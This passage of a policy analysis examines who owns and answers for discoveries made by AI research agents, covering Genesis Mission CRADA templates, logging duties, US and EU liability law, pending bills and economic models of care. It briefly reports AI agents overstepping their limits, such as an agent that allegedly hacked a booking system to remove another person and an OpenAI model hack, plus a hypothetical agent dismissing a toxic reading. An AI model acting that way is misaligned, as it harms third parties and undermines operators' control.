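Training and evaluation logs record how a model was built and how it performed in tests, but not necessarily what the finished agent did when it searched for a drug. A safety reviewer would want to know which of the agent's requests the software refused, but those refusals have nothing to do with training and arguably nothing to do with evaluation.

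The company's lawyers could therefore argue that the clause does not cover the liver reading. The laboratory could answer that nobody can reproduce the agent's choice of compound without knowing which results it had and how it ranked them. The laboratory has the better argument where the agent's choices led directly to the result, but a weaker one for blocked commands and abandoned experiments, because nobody would need records of them to repeat the successful work. The contract could settle this with one more sentence requiring a record of every action the agent takes.

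Other terms require some additional records. The Data Use Agreement requires logging of access to data and models, which would show who opened a file but perhaps not what an agent concluded from it. The funding agreement requires the company to keep records related to its research for three years after its final report, and lets federal auditors inspect them. This would probably protect an existing action log, but it does not clearly require anyone to create one.

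Three years is also short for a medicine. If the company submits its final report in 2028, this duty ends in 2031, when the drug may still be in clinical trials. A patient who falls ill in 2037 could rely on the log only if the company had kept it for some other reason, such as drug regulation or a patent dispute. The logging clause in the Data Use Agreement has no stated time limit. Safety restrictions in that agreement continue after it ends where the law and the funding agreements provide for this, but a duty to keep logs probably does not count as a safety restriction.

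Another term might even reduce logging by AI developers. The parties may use outside computing services only if they have approved them in advance and the services have controls that stop the provider from retaining the project's data or training on it. This protects the drug company's secrets, but if the agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be unable to keep the records that would reveal a recurring fault. Records from many customers might show a pattern where the drug company would see only one odd decision.

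### Human approval, safety reviews and incident reports

The Data Use Agreement requires human approval for safety-critical uses "where applicable". It does not define "safety-critical", so the parties have to decide which of the agent's actions qualify. Handling explosive chemicals with a robot surely would, but ranking compounds on a computer might not, even though a poor ranking could eventually harm more people.

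The parties must also write a plan for managing the risks of their AI systems, following a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any model they release must come with a description of its intended use, limitations and known risks. Before they release a model or data set that could help someone design a pathogen or a chemical weapon, or attack critical infrastructure, they must do a safety assessment and red-team testing, in which people try to make the system do harm.

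These reviews concern what outsiders could do with a model. The drug company would not trigger them by selling a medicine its agent had found, unless the model itself was dangerous and the company released it. A different term is more useful to patients because it bars the parties from making clinical or safety-critical claims based on AI artifacts without proper validation and approval. Drug regulators already require this, so the term adds little for medicines, but it could matter for a new battery material or a reactor part.

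The template also makes each party responsible for its own later use of AI outputs, and says that artifacts are provided "as-is", with no guarantee of accuracy. If the laboratory's model wrongly predicts that a compound is harmless and the company relies on the prediction, the company will find it hard to blame the laboratory. This gives the company a reason to check the prediction, but it also reduces the laboratory's incentive to improve the model.

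The Data Use Agreement requires each party to tell the other promptly about security incidents that affect AI artifacts, such as the theft of a model. An agent overlooking a toxic result would not count as a security incident. The funding agreement requires the company to report a wider range of incidents to the department: any death or injury requiring hospital treatment, a significant failure of a hazard control system, damage of more than $50,000 to government equipment, and any incident likely to attract heavy media coverage. The company would have to report a laboratory explosion, but probably not liver damage in patients, because it would appear long after the project had closed.

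### The open version drops most of these terms

The templates include a second, open version of the Bridge Agreement for projects that will publish their data and models. It seems to be a late addition, since the March edition of the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) lists only one Bridge Agreement in its contents. Fermilab's *Contractor's Obligations Regarding Funding Opportunity Announcement DE-FOA-0003612 Genesis Mission* (2026) requires the open version for projects that include open research, and the standard version with a Data Use Agreement for all others.

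Clause 7 of the standard version contains the company's indemnity for injuries and property damage. The open version replaces it with a clause on open-source licensing and has no indemnity elsewhere. It also does not require a Data Use Agreement, so it imposes no duty to keep training and evaluation logs.

| Subject | Standard Bridge Agreement with Data Use Agreement | Open Bridge Agreement | Funding agreement, for both |
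|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential results | Allowed for a limited period | Not allowed | Depends on the data terms chosen |
| Indemnity | Protects the government and the laboratory's contractor from product injury claims | None | Protects the government from claims resulting from the project |
| Logs | Training, evaluation and access logs | None | Research records kept for three years after the final report |
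| Human approval | For safety-critical uses, where applicable | None | No specific term |
| Safety review before release | For models and data that could enable serious harm | None | Optional wording on robustness and misuse |
| Incident reports | Security incidents, to the other party | None | Injuries, hazard-control failures and other serious events, to the department |
| Power to stop unsafe work on site | Yes | Yes | Yes |

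A company on an open project still has some liability to the government. In the funding agreement, it promises to cover claims "of any character resulting from the project", except those due to the government's fault or covered by certain cost rules. The promise protects the government's officers, agents and employees, but does not name the contractor that runs the laboratory. The contractor might argue that it counts as an agent. If it does not count as one, it loses the protection it would have had under the standard version.

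Dropping the product indemnity from open projects is sensible because it covers products made by the company's licensees, and anyone in the world can become a licensee of an open-source model. Few companies would agree to pay for strangers' mistakes. The Energy Department's standard clause for laboratory contracts also lists publication of the results as a possible reason for an exception to product indemnity, although CRADAs follow separate guidance on this.

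Dropping the safety review is harder to justify. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a dangerous open model needs a review more than a confidential one does. The safety terms probably disappeared because the department had put them in the document that governs confidential data, which open projects no longer need. The team can still sign a Data Use Agreement voluntarily, and the department can write safety requirements into a project's milestones. The funding template includes an optional request for models that people can interpret and control, with protections against misuse.

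For an open project, a company must also submit a data plan explaining how others could validate and replicate its results. If the company publishes its data and model, other scientists can look for errors without anyone's permission. This helps them check whether a result is correct, but it helps less with checking how the agent behaved, because the company can publish both without releasing the agent's action log.

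### The penalties protect inventions more than logs

The funding agreement gives companies stronger incentives to report inventions than to keep good logs. In the version that pays by milestone, a company must disclose its subject inventions and certify the list before it can request payment. If it fails to disclose an invention on time, the government may take ownership of it. The agreement also requires companies to make resulting products substantially in the United States unless the department agrees that this is not commercially feasible. A company that breaks this rule can lose every subject invention from the project, without compensation.

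The templates contain no comparable penalty for missing logs. The department can end a funding agreement if a company breaks its terms, and the laboratory can stop work on its site that violates safety rules. But the department is not a party to the Data Use Agreement, which contains the logging duty. The laboratory would have to notice that the logs were incomplete and decide that this was worth a dispute with its research partner.

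A company with limited staff would probably prioritize the invention reports. The department could change this by making payment depend on a complete action log. It already does something similar for data by requiring companies to certify at some milestones that they have archived documents on their data sources and licences for inspection.

### When no human conceived the discovery

The patent terms may not cover everything a research agent finds. The funding agreement defines an invention as something that "is or may be patentable", that patent law otherwise protects, or that is a new plant variety. In the original story, no human conceived the compound, so US law allows no patent on it. The compound may therefore not be an "invention" under the contract, which would mean it is not a subject invention either. This inference from the definitions may be wrong.

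The duty to disclose an invention begins when an inventor reports it in writing, and the disclosure must name the inventor. If an invention has no inventor, that duty might never begin. Section 3710a also divides inventions by whether an employee of the laboratory or of its partner made them, and an AI agent is not an employee.

The gap may not be real. "May be patentable" is a broad phrase, and people often patent new compounds. The company also needs the patent, so it would probably name a chemist as the inventor. Finally, the standard clause in laboratory contracts forbids the laboratory's contractor to protect or license data as a substitute for submitting an invention disclosure, so a laboratory should not treat a discovery as data merely to avoid the patent rules.

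If the gap exists, the compound's structure would be an output of the AI system, and the data terms would apply. In the standard version, a company that had developed the record alone would own it and could usually keep it confidential for up to five years. But that would not stop a rival from making the molecule, so the company might have less reason to pay for long safety trials.

The government would also lose its power to license other manufacturers on health or safety grounds, because that power applies only to subject inventions. It would have rights in the data that the company delivered, which in an open project are unlimited, but no claim on a patent, because there would be none. The department could close the gap with a definition that covers any discovery an AI system makes during the project, patentable or not. The executive order requested a clear policy on AI-directed experiments,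 which would be an obvious place for this definition.

### Agreements to test AI models are a separate matter

The US government had used a CRADA with AI developers before. In late 2023, NIST invited organisations to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium by signing one, and more than 200 did, including leading AI companies. Their task was to develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI safety, so the agreement was not designed to decide who owns a drug that an AI agent discovers. It is useful mainly as a precedent showing that AI developers will sign a CRADA.

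The government also makes agreements, including new ones in 2026, to test companies' AI models, but these need not be CRADAs. The institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release, were memoranda of understanding. Readers cannot tell from a public announcement of testing whether the agreement assigns inventions, requires logs or makes anyone pay for harm. Testing a model before release is also different from monitoring an agent in a laboratory months later.

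### From templates to working laboratories

The Genesis Mission templates are a starting point for negotiation. They leave blanks for performance requirements and let the parties choose among several ownership terms. A signed agreement could require a full action log or weaken the logging clause. The funding agreement also lets companies black out commercially sensitive parts of a project agreement, even in the copy they give the department.

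Signing the contract does not prove compliance either. Staff at a national laboratory could bypass an approval system, as the researcher in Liu and colleagues' campaign did, and the contract would not show it. Federal auditors have the right to inspect a company's research records, so they could compare a sample of logs with what the robots did.

Even complete logs would not show that a company kept them because of ownership or liability. It might keep them because it promised to, because its scientists need them to repeat an experiment, or because it wants to defend a patent. Comparing the two versions of the Bridge Agreement could help separate some of these causes. If companies on open projects keep action logs as detailed as those on confidential projects, the logging clause is probably not the reason for that detail. If logs on open projects are less detailed, the cause may be the missing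 clause, the missing indemnity, or the kind of team that chooses open research. To tell these apart, the department could add the logging clause to some open projects without adding the indemnity.

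## Who the law holds liable when an AI-made discovery does harm

A CRADA binds only the parties that sign it. The patients in the liver drug case did not sign one, so their claims depend on tort law, the general law of compensation for injuries. Tort law can give an AI developer a financial reason to prevent harm, but only if injured people can make the developer pay.

Their chances depend on how the harm happens. An agent may cause an accident during the research itself. A company may turn the agent's discovery into a defective product, like the liver drug. Or the discovery may work as intended, and someone may use it to hurt people.

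### The claims that US law allows

AI developers already face considerable liability under US law, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care towards the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. To win a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the injury.

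Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove carelessness. US courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add activities to this category. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to apply strict liability to its makers.

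A third option is product liability, which requires a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Claims about design and warnings tend to depend on what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, even though lawyers often call product liability strict. It is also uncertain whether AI software counts as a product. In 2024, software usually did not count unless it was part of a physical object.

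A federal judge in Florida took a broader view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge let product liability claims go ahead if they were about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Axios reports that OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, so more rulings may follow. These cases are an imperfect guide to liability for research agents, because a chatbot deals directly with the person harmed, while a research agent usually has laboratory staff, and often another company, between it and the victim.

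### An accident while the agent works

Suppose the drug company's agent tells a robot to heat two chemicals that react violently, and the explosion injures a technician. In most US states, workers' compensation would pay the technician without proof of fault, and in return the technician could not sue the employer for negligence. That protection does not cover the companies that made the robot and the agent, so the technician's lawyer would consider suing both. This is one of the few situations in which the law gives an injured person a reason to pursue the AI developer.

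The technician would have to show that a careful developer would have acted differently, for example by having the software check every instruction for dangerous mixtures, and that this would have prevented the explosion. The developer might answer that the drug company had approved the chemicals or switched off a warning, which a court could check if there was a good log.

The technician might win even without one. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact without examining the car's data. A court might draw the same inference if a robot mixed two chemicals that are well known to be incompatible.

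Agents can also do damage through a computer. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. A more serious hack by an OpenAI model in July 2026 prompted a House bill that would let the government shut down risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A research agent could similarly break into a database to get results it needs.

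Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have set few precedents on who is liable for harm done by rogue agents or how careful the agents' developers have to be. The developer and the user both influence what an agent does, so each can blame the other.

Some scholars would apply *respondeat superior*, the rule that employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, to AI agents, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes. The people or companies an agent acts for would then be liable for its wrongs. For a licensed research agent, that would most naturally mean the operator. The developer would be affected only if operators demanded safer agents or asked it to share the cost.

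### A defective product built on the discovery

Most US claims over prescription drugs allege inadequate warnings. To win such a claim, the liver patients would have to prove that the drug company knew or should have known about the risk, that it failed to warn doctors properly, and that a proper warning would have prevented their injuries. They would also have to show that the drug, rather than alcohol or hepatitis, damaged their livers. The agent's log would help them prove that the company should have known about the risk, because an unread warning sign in its own files is good evidence of that.

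Suing the AI developer would be much harder. A pill injured the patients, and the developer's agent supplied only information that led to the pill. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, though it suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be one. The patients' lawyers would argue that the agent is more like that software than like the encyclopedia, and the developer's lawyers would argue the opposite.

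A negligence claim avoids that question but runs into a problem with causation. After the agent dismissed the liver reading, the compound still had to get past the drug company's toxicologists, the clinical trials and the regulator. The developer would argue that those checks decided whether anyone got hurt. The patients would have a better case if the developer had advertised the agent for toxicity screening while knowing that it tended to dismiss odd results. Without evidence like that, most of the pressure on the developer would have to come from its customer. (If a national laboratory had taken part, the indemnity in a standard CRADA could shift still more of the cost to the drug company.)

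### Why the patent owner may owe nothing

Injury law bases liability on conduct, such as designing, making or selling a product. Owning a patent does not oblige anyone to make the invention, test it or warn people about it, so a university that only licensed the liver compound would probably owe the patients nothing.

A patent owner can become liable if it helps design the final product, controls the warnings, puts its name on the packet or hides a danger it knew about. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), the California Supreme Court let a negligence claim proceed against a company that had sold its rights to a drug about six years before the mother of the injured children took a generic version. The sale did not end the claim because it rested on the company's earlier responsibility for the drug's warning label. Most other US courts have refused to make brand-name companies pay for injuries from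 generic drugs.

Patents can also serve as evidence. If the drug company had patented a second compound that was easier on the liver, the patients could cite that patent to argue that a safer design existed.

Because ownership and liability are separate, the owner has less incentive to check a discovery. The owner can collect royalties on the medicine without paying for the harm its side effects cause, unless the licence requires the owner to share that cost or lawsuits reduce sales.

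### Misuse of the discovery by others

Suppose the agent's search also turns up a highly toxic compound, and someone makes it and poisons people with it. The poisoner is plainly liable but may be in prison and unable to pay. The victims would look for a company with money to sue, and their case would depend on how the poisoner got the compound.

If the poisoner used the agent to find it, the victims could argue that the developer should have built in better safeguards. US courts increasingly hold that a third party's misuse rules out liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse, so they would find it hard to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers from similar claims even where the misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought allowing such claims would be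 bad for society. Different states may therefore treat AI developers differently.

If the poisoner read about the compound in a scientific paper, the victims would have to sue over publishing the paper, which US free-speech law generally makes difficult when the science is accurate. If the company kept the compound secret and the poisoner stole the file, the victims' claim would be about poor security, and the likely defendant would be the operator.

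Patent law adds to this risk because applicants must publish how to make an invention. If the company had patented the compound, the poisoner might infringe the patent, but the patent's owner, not the victims, could sue for infringement.

### How custom and standards define reasonable care

A company accused of negligence will usually try to show that it did what careful companies do. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs or best practices as strong evidence of carelessness, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Breaking a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred can be even stronger evidence, and is sometimes conclusive.

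A company can follow its industry's custom and still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand found these owners at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Hand later stated the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of injury, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. For a precaution that lowers the risk without removing it, *P* is the reduction in probability. In the earlier example, the toxicity test cost $200,000 and *P* × *L* came to $500,000, so a company that skipped the test would look careless. Juries seldom do this calculation, but lawyers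 often make this kind of argument.

Customary safety practices for research agents are only starting to form. The chemistry agent that Liu and colleagues built had approved limits, automatic refusals and an emergency stop. If most laboratories adopted such controls, any laboratory without them would have trouble defending itself after an accident. Until then, claimants have to persuade a court what a careful developer would do, which Axios describes as harder while norms are still emerging. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

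Early adopters therefore help to set the standard for everyone else, which may also discourage some of them. If a developer publicly promises to review every agent's log, future claimants can measure its conduct against that promise, so its lawyers might prefer to promise less.

### The EU makes software a product

European law is about to become more favourable to claimants. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers those already on sale. Member states must write the new rules into national law by the same date. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot sue a company directly under the directive, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

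Under the directive, claimants must show that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside commercial activity.

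The technician hurt in the explosion could therefore sue the agent's developer as the manufacturer of defective software. The drug company could not recover the cost of its wrecked laboratory under the directive, which allows compensation only for individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes.

The directive makes it easier for the liver patients to sue the drug company but helps them less in suing the AI developer. Under its recitals, which explain how to read it, information is not a product, and a chemical structure on a screen seems to be information. A file that directs a machine to make a physical object is a product, so the agent's instructions to a manufacturing robot might be one too. Makers of defective components are also liable, but the agent is not a component of the pill.

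The drug company's one important defence would be to prove that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can remove this defence. The liver reading would make this very difficult to prove, because the company's own agent had found a sign of the defect.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in October 2026 about the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system.

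### What happens when the log is missing

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. An agent's log may help the company as well as the patients, for example if it shows that a chemist saw the liver reading and ordered two more tests.

Pretrial discovery does not require a US company to create records, but the company must preserve evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. If it then loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets courts order measures to repair the harm to the other side. Courts can tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them.

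The EU directive makes it riskier for a defendant to withhold evidence. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

| What the company did with its agent's log | US federal court | EU directive |
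|---|---|---|
| Kept it but defied an order to disclose it | Penalties, which can include losing the case | The court presumes a defect |
| Deleted it when a lawsuit was likely | Remedies for the harm to the other side, and harsher penalties if the company meant to hide it | Probably a presumption of defect, but national courts will have to decide |
| Deleted it on a routine schedule, with no lawsuit in sight | Usually no penalty | Probably no presumption for failing to disclose |
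| Never kept one | Usually no penalty | Probably no presumption for failing to disclose |

Based on the last two rows, a company could apparently avoid the presumption by keeping very few records. The directive partly closes this gap by requiring courts to presume a defect anyway when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. To rebut that presumption, the company would need evidence, and a log might be the best evidence it could have. European law may therefore encourage companies to keep logs even though the disclosure rule does not directly require them to.

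In the United States, a warning of a possible legal dispute can require a company to keep documents it could otherwise discard. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After receiving such a letter, a company can't easily claim that nobody expected a legal dispute, but the letter can't recover information the company never recorded.

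### Proposals to change US liability law

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, have argued that existing law would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports that legal experts doubt it is strong enough. Several members of Congress want to strengthen it.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this an ambitious liability regime in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would help the victim of an agent that hacked another company's computers. It would help the liver patients less, because ranking a test result as unimportant is hardly an action against them. The proposal is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures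 would not take effect for 18 months.

Other proposals would also make developers easier to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties bring claims against them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters of such penalties argue that they would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). But much of Hawley's party disagrees with his call for new rules (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

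The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI is a product by defining an AI system as a "covered product", according to the bill text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the version on congress.wiki, the injured person in most claims about unsafe design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The liver patients could offer as their alternative an agent that stops and raises an alarm at a toxic reading, but they would still have to prove that the actual agent's design caused their injuries.

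According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September 2026 Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place. Whether state laws stay in force could matter because most injury law comes from the states.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written two model bills for state legislatures. One, on product liability, treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has altered the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts would judge whether a model is defective partly by its human controls, its safety protocols and the testing it received before release. This would give developers a direct reason to record those practices, since they would need the records in court.

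The group's other bill covers only catastrophic harm, but would make developers pay without proof of negligence or a defect. It would exempt operators and universities, and cancel contracts that force others to cover the developer's losses. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Records would matter less in a lawsuit under this bill, because proof of care would be no defence.

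The RISE Act takes the opposite approach. It would offer a safe harbour, meaning protection from some lawsuits, to developers of AI tools for regulated professionals such as doctors if they meet conditions such as disclosing information about their systems. VentureBeat expects better records of where data came from to become evidence that a company met its duty of care. The bill might do little for developers of research agents, because most research chemists do not need a professional licence.

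### Laws that order logs and incident reports

Legislators can also require companies to keep records. A company that obeys will keep them whether or not it fears a lawsuit, which makes it harder to tell how much liability law contributes to record-keeping.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs for at least six months. These rules have not yet taken effect, and when they do, they will probably not cover most research agents. The Act's high-risk categories include hiring and policing but not drug discovery, and the Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

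General-purpose models, such as those behind many research agents, do not get that exemption. Developers of the most powerful models must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. An explosion that seriously hurt a technician could qualify, but a report on one accident contains much less information than a record of everything the agent did.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include losing control of a model when this causes death or injury. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The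 law does not require companies to log every action an agent takes.

Federal requirements may follow. The original FRONTIER Act proposed incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would add incident reporting with civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Eastland notes that in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, but did not specify the consequences for not doing so.

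A mandate can also affect liability. In the United States, breaking a safety law can be evidence of negligence. Under the EU directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A company might therefore obey a logging law partly because it fears a lawsuit.

Studying research agents sold in Europe could help separate these motives. The AI Act's logging duty will not cover many of them, but the companies that sell them will face the new product liability rules. If those companies start keeping fuller logs after 9 December 2026, and similar companies that sell only outside Europe do not, liability law would be a plausible explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out other European requirements and customer demands as causes.

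## What economic models predict

Economists have used simple models of accidents to work out how strict liability and negligence give companies different reasons to take care. These models describe a company that knows the rules, compares costs and cares only about money. No real developer fits that description exactly, but the models can show where a rule should change behaviour and where it is unlikely to.

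### How much care a company buys

Much of the standard theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, starts with a company that can spend money to make an accident less likely. Call its spending *x*, the chance of harm *h*(*x*) and the size of the harm *H*. The best level of spending for society minimises the cost of care plus the average cost of harm:

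*x* + *h*(*x*)*H*

The company reaches that level when one more dollar of care would lower expected harm by one dollar. Economists write this as −*h*′(*x*)*H* = 1, where *h*′(*x*) is the rate at which the chance of harm changes as spending rises.

Under strict liability, the company's costs are the same as society's, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard of care at the best level, the company will take exactly that much care, because spending less would expose it to claims that cost more than it saved and spending more would give it no further protection. Both rules therefore produce the same amount of care, as J. P. Brown first showed in 1973.

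Under strict liability, a court only has to establish the harm, while under negligence it also has to determine how much care the company took and how much would have been best. If courts often get this wrong, companies may spend too much on care for fear of being wrongly found negligent. Mistakes seem likely with research agents because judges have few established customs to go by.

The rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow, a distinction Shavell drew in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose each carefully run search for new compounds earns a company $400,000 but causes an expected $600,000 in harm. Under strict liability, the company would lose money on each search and stop. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it would keep searching. Courts could treat the number of searches as part of reasonable care, but they seldom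 have the information to do so. Shavell gives research and development as an example of behaviour that is hard to include in a negligence standard.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss and take too little care. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem because lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" when it cannot pay what a court orders.

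Suppose an AI developer could spend $3 million on checks that would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. The checks would reduce expected harm by $5 million, which is more than they cost, so society would benefit from them. A developer worth more than $500 million would buy them under either rule. But if the developer can pay only $200 million, the checks would reduce its expected payments under strict liability from $4 million to $2 million. That saving is less than the $3 million cost, so the developer skips the checks.

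Negligence works better here because a developer that buys the checks has met the standard and owes nothing, so spending $3 million on checks saves it the whole $4 million. Negligence would lead any developer with more than $150 million to buy the checks, while strict liability would do so only for those with more than $300 million. Shavell proved that this pattern holds generally in his model. Under strict liability, care starts at zero for the poorest companies and rises gradually with their assets, whereas under negligence it jumps to the best level while the company is still too poor to pay for the whole harm.

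Other economists dispute this advantage. Shavell's model assumes that taking care does not reduce the company's assets. Richard MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money, as it would for a developer. This is because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost its safety budget to the victims anyway. In the example, the chance of that is only 1%, so the checks effectively cost $2.97 million instead of $3 million. Strict liability then works for developers with more than $297 million, and negligence still has the advantage. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue more broadly that negligence usually does not ease the problems caused by bankrupt defendants and by victims who never sue.

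Governments can also address the problem directly by barring companies from a dangerous activity unless they hold enough assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005) analyses such rules. Insurance itself also affects how much care companies take, and the effect depends on what the insurer can observe.

### Whether the company looks for the danger

The models so far assume that the company knows how dangerous its agent is. Developers often don't, and finding out costs money. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) shows that strict liability can give a company the right incentive to find out.

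Suppose there is a one in five chance that an agent tends to dismiss toxic readings. If it has this flaw and nobody repairs it, the expected harm is $20 million. A repair costs $4 million, and a study to find out whether the agent needs one costs $1 million. Without the study, the company can leave the agent alone, which causes $4 million in harm on average, or spend $4 million on a repair that may be unnecessary. With the study, it spends $1 million plus a one in five chance of a $4 million repair, or $1.8 million on average. A company that pays for all the harm it causes would therefore pay for the study.

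Under negligence, a company's incentive to run the study depends on what the court considers. If the court considers only whether the company dealt sensibly with the dangers it knew about, ignorance is a defence and the study is a waste of money. If the court considers whether a careful company would have run the study, skipping it is careless, and the company has a good reason to pay for it.

Even strict liability fails if victims rarely work out what hurt them. If they could trace the harm to the company only 30% of the time, leaving the agent alone would cost the company an average of $1.2 million. The study and any repair would cost $1.8 million, so the company would save money by skipping the study.

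Forcing companies to publish what they learn about product risks may not help. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) compared compulsory and voluntary disclosure and noted that compulsory disclosure helps customers choose but gives firms less reason to look for risks. They found that under strict liability it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory, because customers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk. That reasoning fits a drug company's customers better than strangers harmed by an AI agent, since the strangers never chose the product.

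### Adding credit to the model

None of these models includes a reward for the discovery, so the formula below adds one. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has tested it against real developers.

Suppose one company builds the agent, runs it and owns what it finds. Under strict liability, the company chooses its spending on checking and logging, *x*, to make this amount as large as possible:

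*s*(*x*)*R* − *q*(*x*)*h*(*x*) min(*H*, *A*) − *x*

- *R* is the value of the rights to the discovery, such as a patent.
- *s*(*x*) is the chance of keeping those rights. Good records can raise it, or lower it if they show that no human was the inventor.
- *h*(*x*) is the chance that the discovery or the agent does harm, which checks reduce.
- *H* is the size of the harm and *A* is the most the company can pay. The company pays the smaller of the two, written min(*H*, *A*).
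- *q*(*x*) is the chance that victims trace the harm to the company and prove it. Logs can raise it.

The company keeps spending on safety until the last dollar adds one dollar in patent value and avoided payments combined. The table applies this rule to the same $3 million of checks, which cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%.

| Situation | Gain in patent value | Fall in expected payments | Total gain | Does the company buy the checks? |
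|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay for the whole harm, and victims always trace it | $0 | $5m | $5m | Yes |
| It can pay only $200m | $0 | $2m | $2m | No |
| It can pay only $200m, and the records help its patent | $2m | $2m | $4m | Yes |
| As above, but logging raises tracing from 30% to 60% | $2m | $0 | $2m | No |
| As above, but under negligence | $2m | $1.2m | $3.2m | Yes, narrowly |

In the third row, the records raise the chance that a $100 million patent survives from 80% to 82%, which is worth $2 million. This credit makes up for weak liability, so the company buys the checks.

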